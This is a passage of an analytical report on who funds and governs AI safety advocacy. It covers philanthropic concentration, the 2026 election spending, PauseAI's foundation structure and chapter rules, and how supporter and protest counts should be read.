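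It also adds together grants that funders have already paid, transfers between organisations, and projected commitments. Including transfers can count the same dollar twice. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to researchers, got about 40% of its money from Open Philanthropy in 2022. If a foundation gives such a fund $3 million and the fund passes all of it on to researchers, adding up the grants at both steps gives $6 million, but the researchers have only $3 million to spend.

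Projected commitments can inflate a total even more. The bulletin's forecast for Coefficient in 2026 is two and a half times the value of the foundation's public AI grants in 2025. If a total drawn up in October counted such a forecast in full, it would include $1 billion for a year that had not finished, which is about half the sum Weiss-Blatt attributes to Coefficient.

These objections matter less to Weiss-Blatt's claim that the money is concentrated. The bulletin's compiler, who was trying to help people find grants, put Coefficient's share of the main funders' giving in 2025 at 74%, close to Weiss-Blatt's 71%. So one fortune pays for most philanthropic work on AI safety. Neither set of figures shows that the same fortune runs AI safety advocacy, since both consist largely of money for work other than advocacy.

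### PauseAI's budget

PauseAI spent far less, just under $600,000 between 2023 and mid-2026, or less than $200,000 a year. Coefficient's public AI grants averaged about $1.1 million a day in 2025, so roughly thirteen hours of them equalled PauseAI's spending over three years.

In their appeal for funds, da Rui and Fournes set out annual budgets of $300,000, $1 million and $3.5 million. The smallest would be at least 50% more than PauseAI had been spending, but even the largest is less than 1% of what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025.

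PauseAI's small budget counts against the claim that a few billionaires manufactured it, since they could easily have afforded to spend more. But a small budget does not prove broad support. Thousands of people might have given PauseAI small sums, or two or three might have paid for nearly everything. In the second case, a donor of modest means could have more power over PauseAI than Moskovitz has over a large research institute, because a gift of $100,000 would cover more than half of an average year's spending.

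Da Rui and Fournes also want PauseAI to stay independent of the wider anti-AI movement, some of which they regard as inflammatory. That rules out some allies with members and money, and leaves PauseAI more dependent on people who already worry about extinction, many of whom work for, or have grown rich from, the companies it wants to stop.

### What the funders own

Several of the largest donors own stakes in the industry that the movement wants to restrain. Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and a non-voting observer on its board. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes a New York Times prediction that the investment would be worth billions once the company went public. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a commentary on conflicts of interest, Tallinn led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic in May 2021 and also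 became a board observer. Coefficient has AI investments too, and Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announced that the charity would receive some of the proceeds.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* uses the example of SaferAI, which rates how well AI companies manage risk. Tallinn is SaferAI's main funder, and a researcher from Anthropic advises it on technical projects, including its rating method. The commentary accepts that three downgrades suggest the ratings are not simply favorable, but still objects to the arrangement. It compares Tallinn to an early investor in a drug company who pays for the institute that evaluates the drug. Medical rules would require the institute to disclose this, but no regulator requires it in AI safety.

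Investors may be unwilling to fund advocacy that would reduce the value of their shares, as a halt to training the most capable systems very likely would. But the speed limits and off-switches that Tallinn supports could also cost Anthropic a great deal of money, and Moskovitz has said on social media that AI is advancing too fast for society to control. Moskovitz also said in a statement to the New York Times that he and Tuna had invested in Anthropic "to promote safety". The shares give both men a motive to favour milder demands, but only evidence of a decision would show that they have acted on it. PauseAI's lack of money does not show this, because a foundation with no AI shares might also turn it down if it thinks that protests do not work.

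Share prices also affect how much money there is to give. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, projects that if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public, new AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of the AI companies now rises and falls with their valuations.

Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if AI valuations fell by 80% within two years. One person Chen consulted cited a 10% estimate of the chance of this, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have a lot of their wealth in AI. A group funded by both may think it has two separate sources of income, then lose both in the same crash. Another commenter replied that money might be worth much less in that case anyway, presumably because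 a crash would mean slower progress and less danger.

### Share listings and employee wealth

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* puts the company's valuation at $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) values the pledged shares at about $79 billion, based on the last private price. That is nearly 150 times what the six main funders gave to AI safety in 2025. But the pledge covers philanthropy of every kind and, according to Anthropic's filing, is voluntary and revocable. The founders have not settled who will receive the money or when.

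Anthropic's founders could give away shares without losing much of their control over the company. Sataua describes a structure in which they hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a jointly owned company, while a separate trust can appoint most of the board. A founder stays in the founders' company by keeping 2% of the shares he or she had at the listing. So a founder could become one of the largest donors to AI safety while still helping to run one of the companies that campaigners want to regulate.

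Anthropic has also promised 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the company says it will not use these shares for lobbying or political giving in any country. The fund could instead pay for research or help displaced workers. The OpenAI Foundation has closer ties to its company. It owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion in October 2026, and can appoint OpenAI's board.

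Gifts from ordinary employees may matter more for advocacy than either fund. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation-matching programme, according to Olson, and the company gave three dollars for every dollar its early employees donated. Money already given to charities cannot pay for election campaigns, but a public listing lets employees sell their remaining shares and give the cash to a super PAC or a 501(c)(4) without asking a foundation.

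If hundreds of newly rich employees began to give, the field's concentration index would fall, and campaigners whom Coefficient had turned down could ask someone else for money. But the index would overstate how independent the new donors were of one another, because their wealth would depend on the same few companies' share prices and many of them would be colleagues.

### The money in the 2026 elections

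In mid-October, *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported an analysis that put spending by safety groups and individual donors at $48 million for the 2026 election cycle. These groups and donors had supported candidates of both parties who favoured regulation. The total is 80 times what PauseAI spent in its first three years.

Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by tech workers, had raised $11.7 million across its super PAC and its 501(c)(4), so the public can learn the names of only some of its donors. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) describes how the group targeted both Democrats and Republicans in competitive districts. Some Democrats objected that this might elect Republicans who were less willing to regulate AI. Another new committee, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending.

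Much of this money was a response to the AI industry's political spending. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and takes part in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi he began giving after seeing Leading the Future raise money and back candidates. He had watched the crypto industry's spending shape what politicians were willing to say in 2024 and did not want AI companies to repeat it. Other donors said they cared less about party or particular policies than about the danger that industry money would silence candidates. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000 to the Public First committees, told Transformer much the same. These are the donors' own accounts, but the timing supports them, since Leading the Future was the first of these committees to raise a great deal of money.

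By mid-October, Leading the Future and its affiliated committees had spent $28.4 million and had over $20 million left, according to Hashim and Irwin. Together, that is less than half of the more than $100 million the group launched with. Some of the rest may have gone to Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that Leading the Future funds, and some may have been promises that donors never kept. Greg Brockman, for example, withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million.

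Leading the Future did not get much for its money. It spent $8.2 million to defeat Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, then endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The group also spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Hashim and Irwin conclude that voters wanted regulation and that no amount of money could have changed their minds. That may be too strong, but the group's record shows that funders don't always get what they want from a campaign.

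The $48 million covers many groups and individuals on the safety side, while the $28.4 million covers a single industry network, so these figures don't show that the safety side outspent the whole AI industry. *Democrats Are Playing With the AI Fire* (Gallagher, 2026) puts the combined political spending of the crypto and AI industries at more than $520 million, but it doesn't separate the two, so that total can't be used for this comparison. All of these figures date from before the vote on 3 November and leave out whatever each side spent at the end.

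### Public First Action's undisclosed donors

The sharpest criticism of AI safety money in the elections came from Transformer, a publication that broadly sympathises with the cause. *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* examined Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that passes money to three super PACs: one nonpartisan, one supporting Democrats and one supporting Republicans. Public First Action had disclosed only one donor, Anthropic, which gave $20 million on condition that the group did not use it to influence federal elections.

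According to their filings, the super PACs received at least $5.5 million from Public First Action. Anthropic's condition meant that none of this could be its money, so Transformer concluded that the full amount had come from people the public could not identify. Transformer called this ironic for a group that lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue. Public First Action said its policy was not to comment on its donors. Cohen, who had given openly to the super PACs, thought the arrangement "seems pretty standard".

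Leading the Future behaved better than its opponents by naming all the donors to its super PAC, but it was not fully open. Build American AI almost certainly has anonymous donors, and the AI company Perplexity, which may not spend money on elections because it is a government contractor, gave $100,000 through a legally separate body. Public First Action's defence is that its opponents' donors are richer and might retaliate against individuals. That could justify anonymity for a junior employee at an AI company, but hardly for a wealthy donor who wants to influence who sits in Congress.

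These disclosures are enough to calculate a rough concentration index, the sum of each funder's squared share of income. If Public First Action had received only Anthropic's $20 million and $5.5 million from others, Anthropic's share was about 78%, which adds 0.62 to the index. The remaining 22% adds almost nothing if it came from many people, and about 0.05 if it came from one. The index is therefore between 0.62 and 0.66, equivalent to about one and a half equal funders.

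The $5.5 million is a minimum, and more money from other donors would lower the index. If others had given $20 million in small amounts, Anthropic's share would be half and the index about 0.25. Even then, Anthropic would be by far the largest donor and could do serious damage by leaving.

Anthropic's condition also limits its influence less than it seems to. Public First Action has to pay for staff, polling and advertisements about AI policy whether or not it takes part in elections. If Anthropic's money covers those costs, more of the other donors' money can go to the super PACs without anyone at Anthropic breaking the condition.

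This is evidence that Public First Action depends on Anthropic, but it does not show that Anthropic leads it. The group has continued to spend on candidates with their own record on the issue. In October the Public First super PAC gave another $3 million to a committee that supported Scott Wiener, whom Hashim and Irwin call a longtime advocate of AI safety. Wiener held these views before Public First existed, so the gift is a clear example of Public First choosing a candidate who already agreed with it.

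### Employees who give

Employees of AI companies are hard to place in any account of who leads the movement. Besides Dario Amodei, the named donors to the Public First committees include Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Peter Lofgren, a researcher there. Curi names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI among the individual donors.

Donors to a super PAC are not members in the strict sense, because they get no vote on how it spends their money. A large donor may have informal access to the director. But a tech worker who gives $500 to Guardrails Alliance has no more formal power over it than any other supporter, even if the group speaks on tech workers' behalf.

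Whether gifts from people at AI companies count as industry money depends on the person. Greg Brockman and his wife gave to Leading the Future in a "personal capacity", but Transformer is somewhat sceptical of this because it lets OpenAI say that it is staying out of the elections. If Brockman's gift counts as industry money, Amodei's does too. Both men run companies whose value depends on what Congress does, and their beliefs about AI can't be separated from their firms' interests. Regulation might not hurt Anthropic, since mandatory safety tests would cost less for a company that already runs them than for a rival that does not.

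Cerón Uribe, by contrast, worked for OpenAI but gave money to the side opposing the main committee against regulation, which OpenAI's president had helped to fund. It would make little sense to call the gift OpenAI's money. Curi sees a wider pattern of researchers at AI companies pushing for policies that their employers do not always want. Leike's case is less clear because his gift went in the same direction as Anthropic's $20 million, which might suggest that he was following his employer's interest. But he held his opinions before he joined Anthropic, having resigned from OpenAI in 2024 because he thought it was neglecting safety.

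It is best to count all of these people as donors and record their employers separately. Anthropic's $20 million then counts as industry money, and Amodei's $1 million as both a personal and an industry gift. Cerón Uribe is a donor who works in the industry, while Eliosoff and Cohen are just donors. Tracing wages past the employer is unnecessary. Aryan Bhatt, another donor named by Curi, works at Redwood Research, which runs on Coefficient's grant, but that does not make Bhatt's political gifts Moskovitz's. A schoolteacher's donation to a candidate, similarly, does not come from the government.

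## What governing documents show about who decides

A campaign's governing documents can show who appoints its board, who sets its policy and whether members can vote anyone out. These documents include the articles or bylaws its founders registered and any charters and procedures its leaders have written since. Grant records rarely show who has the right to appoint or remove leaders.

PauseAI deserves the closest look because it calls itself a citizens' movement, has published much about its internal rules, and changed them substantially in 2025 and 2026.

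### A foundation without members

Dutch campaigners can choose between two common legal forms. An association (*vereniging*) has members, who take the important decisions at a members' meeting. A foundation (*stichting*) has a board but no members, and the board can amend the articles, according to *Foundation*, a guide from the Netherlands Chamber of Commerce and Statistics Netherlands.

PauseAI is a foundation. In an early planning post on PauseAI's Discord server, the organiser who proposed this form noted that it "does not have to do with membership like a 'vereniging' [association] does". The organiser proposed it because the group needed a legal entity to receive money and a charitable foundation would pay no tax. Volunteers ended up without a vote, though nothing in the post suggests that the organiser wanted to deny them one.

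PauseAI's *Legal Information* dates the foundation to February 2024, nine months after the first protest, and lists three directors: Joep Meindertsma, the founder (chair), Michiel van den Ingh (treasurer) and Otto Barten (secretary). They manage the foundation's money and are unpaid, except for expenses.

A foundation's articles set out how directors join and leave the board. In many foundations the sitting directors choose their successors, but the articles could give national chapters a say. The board could later remove that right by amending the articles, unless the articles made such a change difficult. An association's members are in a stronger position because they have their own meeting.

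Dutch charity rules bar a charitable foundation's employees from serving as its directors if it has only one board, as PauseAI seems to. PauseAI's paid chief executive therefore can't sit on the board that oversees him unless the foundation adds a separate supervisory board.

### The reorganisation after December 2025

Until the end of 2025, a loose leadership group of about twenty people shaped PauseAI's direction. Da Rui and Fournes recall that different people turned up to each meeting. In November 2025 PauseAI named a leadership team of eight on its website, including the heads of the American, British and French groups. Meindertsma was both chief executive and a director. Volunteer teams had their own leaders, and PauseAI said the national groups were responsible for strategy in their own countries.

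In December, Maxime Fournes, who had built the French chapter, took over as chief executive, and Meindertsma stayed on as chair of the board. By March 2026 PauseAI had an executive team of three paid staff: Fournes, the organising director Irina Tavera and the communications director Jonathan Moody. They set strategy, allocate resources and coordinate the federation. The board approves the strategy, the annual budget and major structural changes, but keeps out of daily business. Each volunteer team now has a paid staff member responsible for it, although a volunteer may still lead it day to day.

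Senior volunteers and chapter leads can give their opinions through an invitation-only advisory council that meets once a month. The council works on the principle of "disagree and commit", so its members may argue against a proposal but must respect the executive team's decision.

The same three people sat on the board before and after the change, and the foundation they headed never had voting members, so this was not simply a case of paid staff taking power away from members. Volunteers and chapter heads lost their place in the meetings where people made the decisions, and they can now advise the three people who make them. This fits Robert Michels's theory that organisations tend to come under the control of a few leaders.

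The old arrangement wasn't necessarily more democratic. When different people attend each meeting, a volunteer who was absent may not know who was responsible for a decision. Jo Freeman made this complaint about groups without acknowledged leaders. PauseAI now records each significant decision with the names of those who made it, the date and the reasons. However, it keeps those records in an internal workspace, while much of the earlier decision-making took place on a Discord server that any volunteer could join. Volunteers can now more easily tell who is responsible for a decision, but they may see less of the discussion that leads to it.

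### What chapters decide for themselves

In the Federation Charter of 26 March 2026, PauseAI Global (2026) promises local groups and chapters "significant local autonomy" and respect for their "sovereignty". A local group can be quite informal, but it needs approval from its country's chapter lead or the organising director before it can use PauseAI's resources or appear on PauseAI's website. A chapter must show that it can sustain campaigns and keep a core team together, and it gets more support in return.

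Every chapter adopts PauseAI's core values, mission statement, public positions, messaging guidance and code of conduct. It may add to them but not contradict them. Da Rui and Fournes say that chapters decide almost everything else. The German chapter, for example, issued its own statement, signed by 152 professors, calling on the government to support "red lines" for AI. The French chapter collected AI safety pledges from candidates in municipal elections, then ran a separate campaign around a G7 summit and packaged it for other chapters to copy.

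National groups also lobby their own politicians, and many have their own websites and legal entities. PauseAI offers them small grants but encourages them to raise their own money. For federation-wide campaigns, the executive team chooses the theme after consulting chapter leaders, and each chapter adapts it.

PauseAI's global organisation keeps several powers over the chapters, the most important of which is that it can revoke their licence to use the PauseAI name. In mid-2026 da Rui and Fournes were also arranging for it to own the website domains and social media channels that chapters depend on, so that it could withdraw those too. Local groups pass regional media requests to their national chapter, and important or national requests go to Moody. Under these rules, a chapter leader who wanted to criticise PauseAI's message in a national newspaper would first have to go to Moody, who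 is in charge of that message.

How PauseAI Global supervises chapter leads depends on who pays them. It pays the directors of chapters that it considers strategically important, and Tavera manages those directors. Other chapter leads are volunteers or work for their own chapter, so they have no PauseAI Global salary to lose if they refuse a request. PauseAI asks all national leaders to meet the organising director every month, share the notes of their strategy meetings and recruit a minimum number of volunteers. It describes these baselines as targets and accepts that some chapters will miss them.

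PauseAI's global organisation probably can't dissolve a chapter that has its own legal entity and bank account, but it can take away the name under which the chapter recruited people, so "sovereignty" is too strong a word for this arrangement. PauseAI also changed its description of national groups in March 2026, from being responsible for national strategy to adapting global strategy to local conditions. That may be only a change of wording, since the German and French campaigns suggest that chapters still have plenty of freedom in practice.

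PauseAI's centre has power over individuals through the code of conduct. A safeguarding contact handles reports of harassment, threats and similar behaviour, and penalties range from an informal reminder to a permanent ban. Disagreeing with PauseAI's policy is not an offence. Complaints about senior leaders should go to an outside adviser or a contact on the board, but the published code gives that person's name as "to be confirmed".

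### PauseAI France and PauseAI US

The French chapter is more likely to be member-led than the global organisation. *Pause IA*, a profile by makesense on a French jobs site, describes the chapter as an *association*, the French counterpart of a Dutch *vereniging*. The chapter has its own paid staff and at least a hundred paying members.

Pause IA's paying members probably have a vote, but this depends on the chapter's statutes, and its legal form alone doesn't prove it. *Création d’une association*, a French government guide on loiret.gouv.fr, explains that associations by custom follow one person, one vote. They typically have a general assembly and a board, and the board elects the president, treasurer and secretary. But the 1901 law that governs associations requires only a name, a purpose and a registered seat, so the founders could lawfully reserve some votes for themselves.

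MSH Mondes' *Statuts type association* (2023), a guide for academic journals that want to become associations, says that amending the statutes requires an extraordinary general assembly with stricter majority and attendance rules than usual. The statutes are also public, and anyone may ask the French administration to see them. If Pause IA follows this model, its leaders would find it much harder to abolish the members' vote than the Dutch board would to rewrite its own articles.

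Members of PauseAI France can vote out their own leaders, but they have no vote on the Dutch board, which oversees the organisation that licenses their chapter's name. They have other ways to put pressure on the board. Da Rui and Fournes call PauseAI France their first self-sustaining chapter, and the global organisation would lose its best example of success if the chapter left.

Longterm Wiki lists PauseAI US as a separate 501(c)(3), and Holly Elmore is its executive director. That tax status lets the founders choose whether to give members a vote. In one recruitment notice, PauseAI US asked for volunteers with some knowledge of AI governance to run its local groups for five to ten hours a week. Volunteers applied to the national organisation, so the local organisers recruited this way were chosen by headquarters rather than elected by local supporters.

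In early 2026 PauseAI still listed Elmore among the leaders of its national chapters, but PauseAI has since publicly disendorsed PauseAI US. In the discussion under *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, one commenter imagined a funder making a deal with Elmore for her to hand over the name "PauseAI US" and start a new organisation. Such a deal would hardly be needed if the global organisation could take back the name, so the revocable licence probably did not bind the American group. The commenter also assumed that a donor might be able to settle a dispute in which the donor had no formal role.

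### Drift and capture

Da Rui and Fournes defend central control as a protection against drift and capture. A movement that grows quickly will attract people who care about something else, and an organised faction might join to change its aims. They treat chapters that depart from the core message as an early warning. They think capture would be reversible, since the centre could revoke the captured chapter's licence. They model the federation on an octopus, whose arms contain most of its neurons and can each act without waiting for the brain. They argue that purely top-down organising is expensive and has no grassroots legitimacy, while purely bottom-up organising is ineffective and "easy to capture".

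The danger seems real because the PauseAI Australia director estimates that about half of recruits care much less about extinction than about other complaints. If all recruits could vote at an annual meeting, just over half of them could turn PauseAI into a campaign about jobs or data centres, and the volunteers who joined because of extinction would have built an organisation for a different cause.

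The reply is that PauseAI's members can express their views but have no power over decisions. For example, one participant in the discussion under *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* had asked a volunteer who attends the federation's international meetups to raise a topic there. The leaders might well listen, but nobody could make them act on it. Members who remained unhappy could leave, and so could a whole chapter, though the chapter would need a new name.

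Central control also doesn't prevent leaders from drifting away from the original aim. Da Rui and Fournes write that the pause is a means to an end, and that if a better way to prevent catastrophe emerged, "we would back it". Under the current rules, the executive team could propose the new aim and three directors could approve it. Chapters would then have to avoid contradicting the new public position, even if most of their members had joined to demand a pause. A large donor who wanted a milder message would need to persuade only a few people.

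To give members a say in its leadership while protecting its mission, PauseAI could let chapters elect one or two directors, or let members elect the whole board but require a very large majority to change the mission statement. Neither would fully protect the mission, because a new board could interpret it differently. Elections also take money and staff time, which PauseAI can barely spare, and it would have to decide which online volunteers could vote. But the fear that the mission will drift is a better argument for making it hard to change than for giving members no say over who runs the organisation.

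### Campaigns that collect signatures

The larger staff-run campaigns ask much less of their supporters than PauseAI does. Team Human, for example, is fronted by video creators with more than 300 million subscribers between them. Visitors to its *Keep Humans in Control of AI* can sign a ready-made statement calling for a global slowdown through international agreements. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, promises to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. Signing may influence a legislator, but it gives supporters no right to edit the statement or direct the center.

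ControlAI has a similar relationship with its supporters. Its *Superintelligent AI* invites visitors to take action to prohibit superintelligent AI, and lists the campaign's supporters. The Future of Life Institute also asks the public to take action or donate. Supporters of either group can decline to help with a campaign they dislike, but that gives them less influence than a vote would, particularly at the Future of Life Institute, which received most of its money in one very large gift.

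Formal power in AI safety advocacy organisations belongs to a board, and the bylaws determine who appoints it. Some American nonprofits' bylaws define the directors as the only members, so a rule that the members elect the board means that the board elects itself. Some charities also have a linked lobbying group, as the Center for AI Safety does with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. In many such pairs, the charity appoints some or all of the lobbying group's directors, which can leave one small board in control of both.

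Encode and Stop AI ask more of the people who take part. Encode began as a student network built by young volunteers, but that history doesn't give later volunteers a vote on its board. Stop AI's organisers depend on activists willing to risk arrest. These activists could have a good deal of power without a formal vote, because a leader cannot blockade an office alone and each activist has to agree to take part every time.

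### A coalition and a proposed membership group

The Pro-Human AI Coalition names five co-founders. Two of them run it, Tomicah Tillemann as chief executive and Lara Galinsky as executive director. The other three are Frank McCourt, who founded Project Liberty; Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute; and Max Henderson, who co-founded Ergo Impact. Those three organizations also hold three of the five seats on the steering committee.

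This overlap suggests that the coalition's founders arranged seats for their own organisations, which would be normal for a new alliance. The coalition's website does not explain how the committee will fill a vacancy or whether the fifty or more member organisations can replace the committee. Members can presumably leave, and a mass departure would embarrass a coalition that advertises its breadth. But a small member nonprofit probably has much less influence than an organisation whose founder helped create the coalition.

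In November 2026, Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, proposed Firebell as a possible "membership group" in *Memo* (Grace, 2026). Individuals would join by endorsing a single statement that calls AI an emergency and a grave danger to humanity. Members would then "make noise" and recruit others. They might write to politicians, bring up the subject at a family dinner or ring bells across a city at eight every evening.

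Members would have a private forum and a collection of guides to these activities, which they could add to and vote on. Grace hopes a single statement will limit drift and make any drift easier to police. Da Rui and Fournes want to limit drift with a charter and a licence, which take more staff to enforce.

In Grace's outline, members would vote on tactics. This would give them more say than petition signers have, but for Firebell to be member-led, they would also need a vote on the statement or on who runs the forum. When Grace published the memo, she had not settled the wording and was asking readers what would make them join. Early recruits could therefore have more influence over Firebell's basic rules than later ones, even if the rules give everyone the same rights.

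| Organisation | Who chooses the board | Do members vote? | Local autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI Global | Whoever its articles specify; the board can amend them | No, because a Dutch foundation has no members | Chapters run their own campaigns but may not contradict the central message |
| PauseAI France | Its members, if it follows French custom | Probably | Has its own staff and campaigns; the name belongs to the centre |
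| PauseAI US | Whoever its bylaws specify | Its tax status does not require a vote | The national organisation recruits volunteers to run local groups |
| ControlAI, Future of Life Institute, Center for AI Safety | Whoever their bylaws or articles specify | Signing or donating gives no vote | Supporters respond to requests from staff |
| Pro-Human AI Coalition | Three of five steering seats belong to co-founders' organisations | No published voting rule | Members are independent organisations |
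| Firebell (proposed) | Not settled | On guides to action | Members choose how to make noise |

### Influence without a formal role

Formal rules can give a misleading impression of who has influence. PauseAI's three directors make the final decisions on strategy, but they are unpaid, and they presumably learn much of what they know about the organisation from the executives whose plans they approve. If they usually accept those plans, staff lead PauseAI in practice, even though the board is legally in charge. Meindertsma may have more influence than his one vote in three suggests, because the other directors might hesitate to overrule the person who started the movement.

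A donor can influence an organisation without a board seat or a veto in its articles. Da Rui and Fournes want to hire a fundraiser so that PauseAI is "never again one grant away from closing". When an organisation is that close to closing, its leaders will think about the next grant before they say anything that might offend the grantmaker.

Volunteers can also have more power than the rules give them. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that chapters delivered PauseAI's most visible achievements of early 2026, including the London march and the conference at the European Parliament, and that most of the planning predated the new executive team. The executives control the name and the strategy, but they would have little to show a funder if the chapters stopped work. No rule gave the French chapter a say in running the federation, but Fournes spent most of his two years as an unpaid full-time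 volunteer building that chapter before he became the federation's chief executive.

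## What counts of supporters and volunteers show

PauseAI's leaders depend on the volunteers in its chapters, so it matters how many volunteers there are and how much they do. Campaign groups publish many figures about their supporters, but these count very different things, from typing an email address into a web form to giving up a job to organise full time.

Da Rui and Fournes borrow a test from Charles Tilly, who studied social movements. Tilly thought political leaders notice a movement when it combines worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. A petition with a million names has numbers but may have little commitment behind it, while twenty people who write to the same politician every month for years are committed but few.

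### Turnout at protests

PauseAI's protests have grown since May 2023, when a handful of people protested in Brussels. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said of the first British protest, held outside Google DeepMind's London office that year, "There were just the two of us" (Foot 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). In February 2026 about 300 people marched in London, but PauseAI organised that march with groups that campaign against AI's present-day harms, so some of the marchers were there for other reasons.

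At least one protest since February has been larger. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reports that about 1,000 people attended a PauseAI rally on 21 November 2026, which PauseAI called its largest so far. That is more than three times the February turnout. The number may be PauseAI's own estimate, and organisers tend to overestimate turnout, but even 600 people would have been twice as many as in February.

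Two weeks later, hundreds of people marched through London to Downing Street behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The climate group Extinction Rebellion and a newer group, Pull The Plug, organised the march. Some placards read "Stop AI before it stops us", but Mills reports that the marchers also objected to the energy that data centres use.

American street protests have been smaller, at least in San Francisco, where many of the AI companies are based. Torrez (2026) reports in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* that about two dozen people joined a morning rally outside a technology conference on 17 September 2026. Millions of people had read Jacob Coxon's resignation post only days earlier.

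On 20 October a new nonprofit, Irreplaceable, held a national walkout to demand a freeze on AI development, with rallies in 50 cities and college campuses. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) again puts the crowd at about two dozen, this time outside OpenAI's office. If every rally had been that size, about 1,200 people would have taken part nationwide. The true total could be much higher, since one big march in New York would draw more people than dozens of small rallies. Both San Francisco rallies also took place on weekdays, when most people are at work.

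Pictures are a poor way to check these counts. Transformer describes AI-generated coverage of a March 2026 rally outside Anthropic's office. The coverage was illustrated with a picture of a dense crowd around a woman screaming into a megaphone.

### From answering a poll to running a chapter

The table ranks the published figures by how much each activity requires of a person. The ranking is approximate, because someone who pays dues by standing order may do less than someone who writes a careful letter.

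| Level | What the person does | Published figures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll respondent | Answers when a pollster asks | 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity | *Politico* poll |
| Signatory | Gives a name and an email address | "Tens of thousands" signed up to PauseAI UK within days in September 2026 | Foot |
| Letter-writer | Sends a message to a politician | "Thousands" of emails in PauseAI's twelve-chapter campaign; an estimated 1,000 or more in a later French one | da Rui and Fournes |
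| Protester | Gives up a few hours and appears in public | About 300 in February 2026 and 1,000 in November | da Rui and Fournes; Mills |
| Volunteer | Works unpaid, often every week | About 200 applications a month | da Rui and Fournes |
| Dues-payer | Pays regularly and may have a vote | More than 100 in France | da Rui and Fournes |
| Organiser | Recruits and trains other people | About 80 people trained at a conference in Brussels; more than fifteen national groups to lead | da Rui and Fournes |

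There are tens of thousands of signatories, but only about a hundred dues-paying members in PauseAI's strongest chapter. One figure is from Britain and the other from France, but differences between the two countries are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

Several of the figures also measure something slightly different from the number of people involved. In PauseAI's campaign about an AI summit in India, supporters from twelve chapters sent thousands of emails to politicians in fourteen countries. If "thousands" means between 2,000 and 9,000, that is an average of about 170 to 750 emails per chapter. Fewer people than that took part, because one supporter can email several politicians. PauseAI could not track participants before this campaign, so it has no reliable record of how participation grew between 2023 and 2025, apart from the size of its protests.

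The 200 monthly applications would total 2,400 in a year, but they are offers to help, and some applicants may never get a task. Da Rui and Fournes admit that newcomers across the federation arrive faster than PauseAI can take them in, and they don't say how many are still active a few months later.

The number of national groups is even harder to interpret. PauseAI France has launched ten local groups since December 2025, while the chapters in Romania and Spain began only in 2025, with one or two projects each. Da Rui and Fournes recall that some young groups collapsed when one or two volunteers got busy or moved away. A count of fifteen groups may therefore include several that rely on two or three people.

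A few people do become heavily involved quickly. By his own account, one software developer learned about the risks from podcasts in 2025, joined PauseAI's online community early in 2026 and went to its Brussels conference in February, where he first met others who shared his fears. He then quit his job and has volunteered full time since March. Other participants founded PauseAI Belgium within weeks of the conference. In Germany, a full-time volunteer travels to cities where somebody wants to start a group and helps to hand out leaflets and run the group's first event. Organisers like these recruit others, so eighty trained people could eventually matter more than thousands of emails.

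PauseAI is one of the groups that try to organise the public. Vael Gates, who founded the campaign Humans in Control and used to work full time in grassroots advocacy, compiled a survey of them in November 2026. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) warns that most of the groups wrote their own summaries and that nobody has independently verified the claims. Gates thinks grassroots advocacy may be the most underfunded area of AI safety, given its urgency and potential. Gates also thinks a lack of money makes groups timid, so they pass up opportunities.

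Groups that want money and volunteers have a reason to choose their most impressive numbers, and this applies to PauseAI's figures as much as to those in Gates's roundup. But a group willing to invent its figures would probably claim more than a hundred paying members or 300 marchers. PauseAI's small, specific numbers are more believable than its vague claim of "thousands" of emails.

### Why so few of the worried take part

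In a *Politico* poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, which would amount to roughly 170 million adults. Even if all fifty rallies in the October walkout drew 1,000 people each, a very generous assumption, the total of 50,000 would be only about one in 3,400 of those adults. In McCarthy and Zald's terms, the cause has an enormous number of adherents (people who share its goals) and very few constituents (people who contribute resources to it).

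One reason is that people can hold an opinion without caring much about it. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its possible worries about AI, below lost jobs and damage to human relationships, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. This is compatible with the *Politico* poll, because a person may call extinction a moderate risk when a pollster asks about it but worry more about work.

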